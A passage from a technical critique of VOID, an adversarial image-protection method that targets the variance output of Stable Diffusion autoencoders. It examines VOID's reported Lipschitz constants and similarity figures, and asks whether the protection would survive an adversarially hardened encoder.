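VOID's case for attacking the variance rests on Lipschitz constants for five encoders:

| Encoder | Mean | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, D16 version | 0.88 | 12.76 | 14.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.6 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 | 4.6 |
| SDXL, EQ version | 0.87 | 3.91 | 4.5 |

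*VOID* doesn't state the norm, images or method behind these figures, or whether the variance constants apply to σ or to its logarithm. If they apply to the logarithm, a large constant may still mean little change in the code, so the ratio doesn't show which output lets an attacker do more damage.

The constants for the mean are also hard to reconcile with VOID's other results if they are meant as worst-case limits in the L2 norm. On a 256 × 256 colour image, a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 27.8 on the SD-VAE's pixel scale, so a constant of 0.67 would let the mean move by at most 19. Yet in VOID's results, older protections with this budget left codes with an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 to the originals. For a code with 4,096 components and a standard deviation of 1, that similarity requires a movement of at least 49. Unless the older protections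 also raised σ considerably, the mean must have moved much further than the constant allows.

The constants may instead describe the response to typical or random changes. This would make them a poor guide to attacks.

In Camuto and colleagues' small VAEs, most of the damage came through the mean. VOID's ablation removes parts of the protection method but, unlike their test, doesn't separate the effects of the encoder's two outputs, the mean and the standard deviation σ. The variance term could therefore be moving the mean as well. The VOID paper reports that the similarity between the protected and original codes falls to 0.00. If the mean stayed the same, the noise would have to be roughly 200 times as strong as the code to bring the similarity below 0.005, where it rounds to 0.00. So either σ grows enormously or the mean also changes. Repeating Camuto and colleagues' test on the SD-VAE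 would show which.

### VOID against a hardened encoder

*VOID* doesn't evaluate an adversarially trained encoder, and the studies by Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues predate it. In its closest test, an adversary fine-tunes the whole editor, including the autoencoder, to reproduce the protected picture. This took about two hours and 79 GB of memory on one processor. The results were badly blurred, with an FID of 247 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 199 on version 2.1.

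That adversary differs from a developer who hardens an encoder once on many clean photographs. In a second version, the developers added a KL term to counteract the rise in variance, and the FIDs fell to 219 and 176. But this term pulls σ towards 1, while the SD-VAE's normal σ is close to zero. It would reduce an extremely large σ but still favour codes far noisier than the denoiser normally receives. The test is therefore weak evidence about an encoder trained to keep σ small when its input changes.

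It isn't clear whether SRL-VAE would do better. Its originality loss covers the log-variance as well as the mean, but only on clean images. On perturbed images, slightly raising the SD-VAE's tiny σ hardly changes the reconstruction, so PGD would get almost no signal to raise it further, and training might never include the perturbations that VOID uses. But the mean and variance outputs share most of the encoder's layers, so making those layers less sensitive could protect both.

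Finding out would take two tests on the hardened encoder, one with VOID perturbations computed on the original encoder and one with VOID perturbations computed on the hardened encoder. If the perturbations from the original encoder fail, protected pictures already online lose their protection against any service that adopts the new encoder, and the owners can't update copies that others have saved. If they still work, the encoder's resistance to PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze doesn't extend to attacks on the variance, and developers would need to include σ in the training loss.

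If the newly computed perturbations work, owners can protect new pictures as long as the encoder's weights are public, but a saboteur could use the same method to spoil other people's edits or poison training data. If even well-adapted perturbations fail, developers have a more reliable encoder, and owners who object to the use of their pictures have to rely on measures outside the image. Zhao and colleagues recommend records of where a picture came from and enforcement by platforms, although neither would stop someone from editing a downloaded picture on a private computer.
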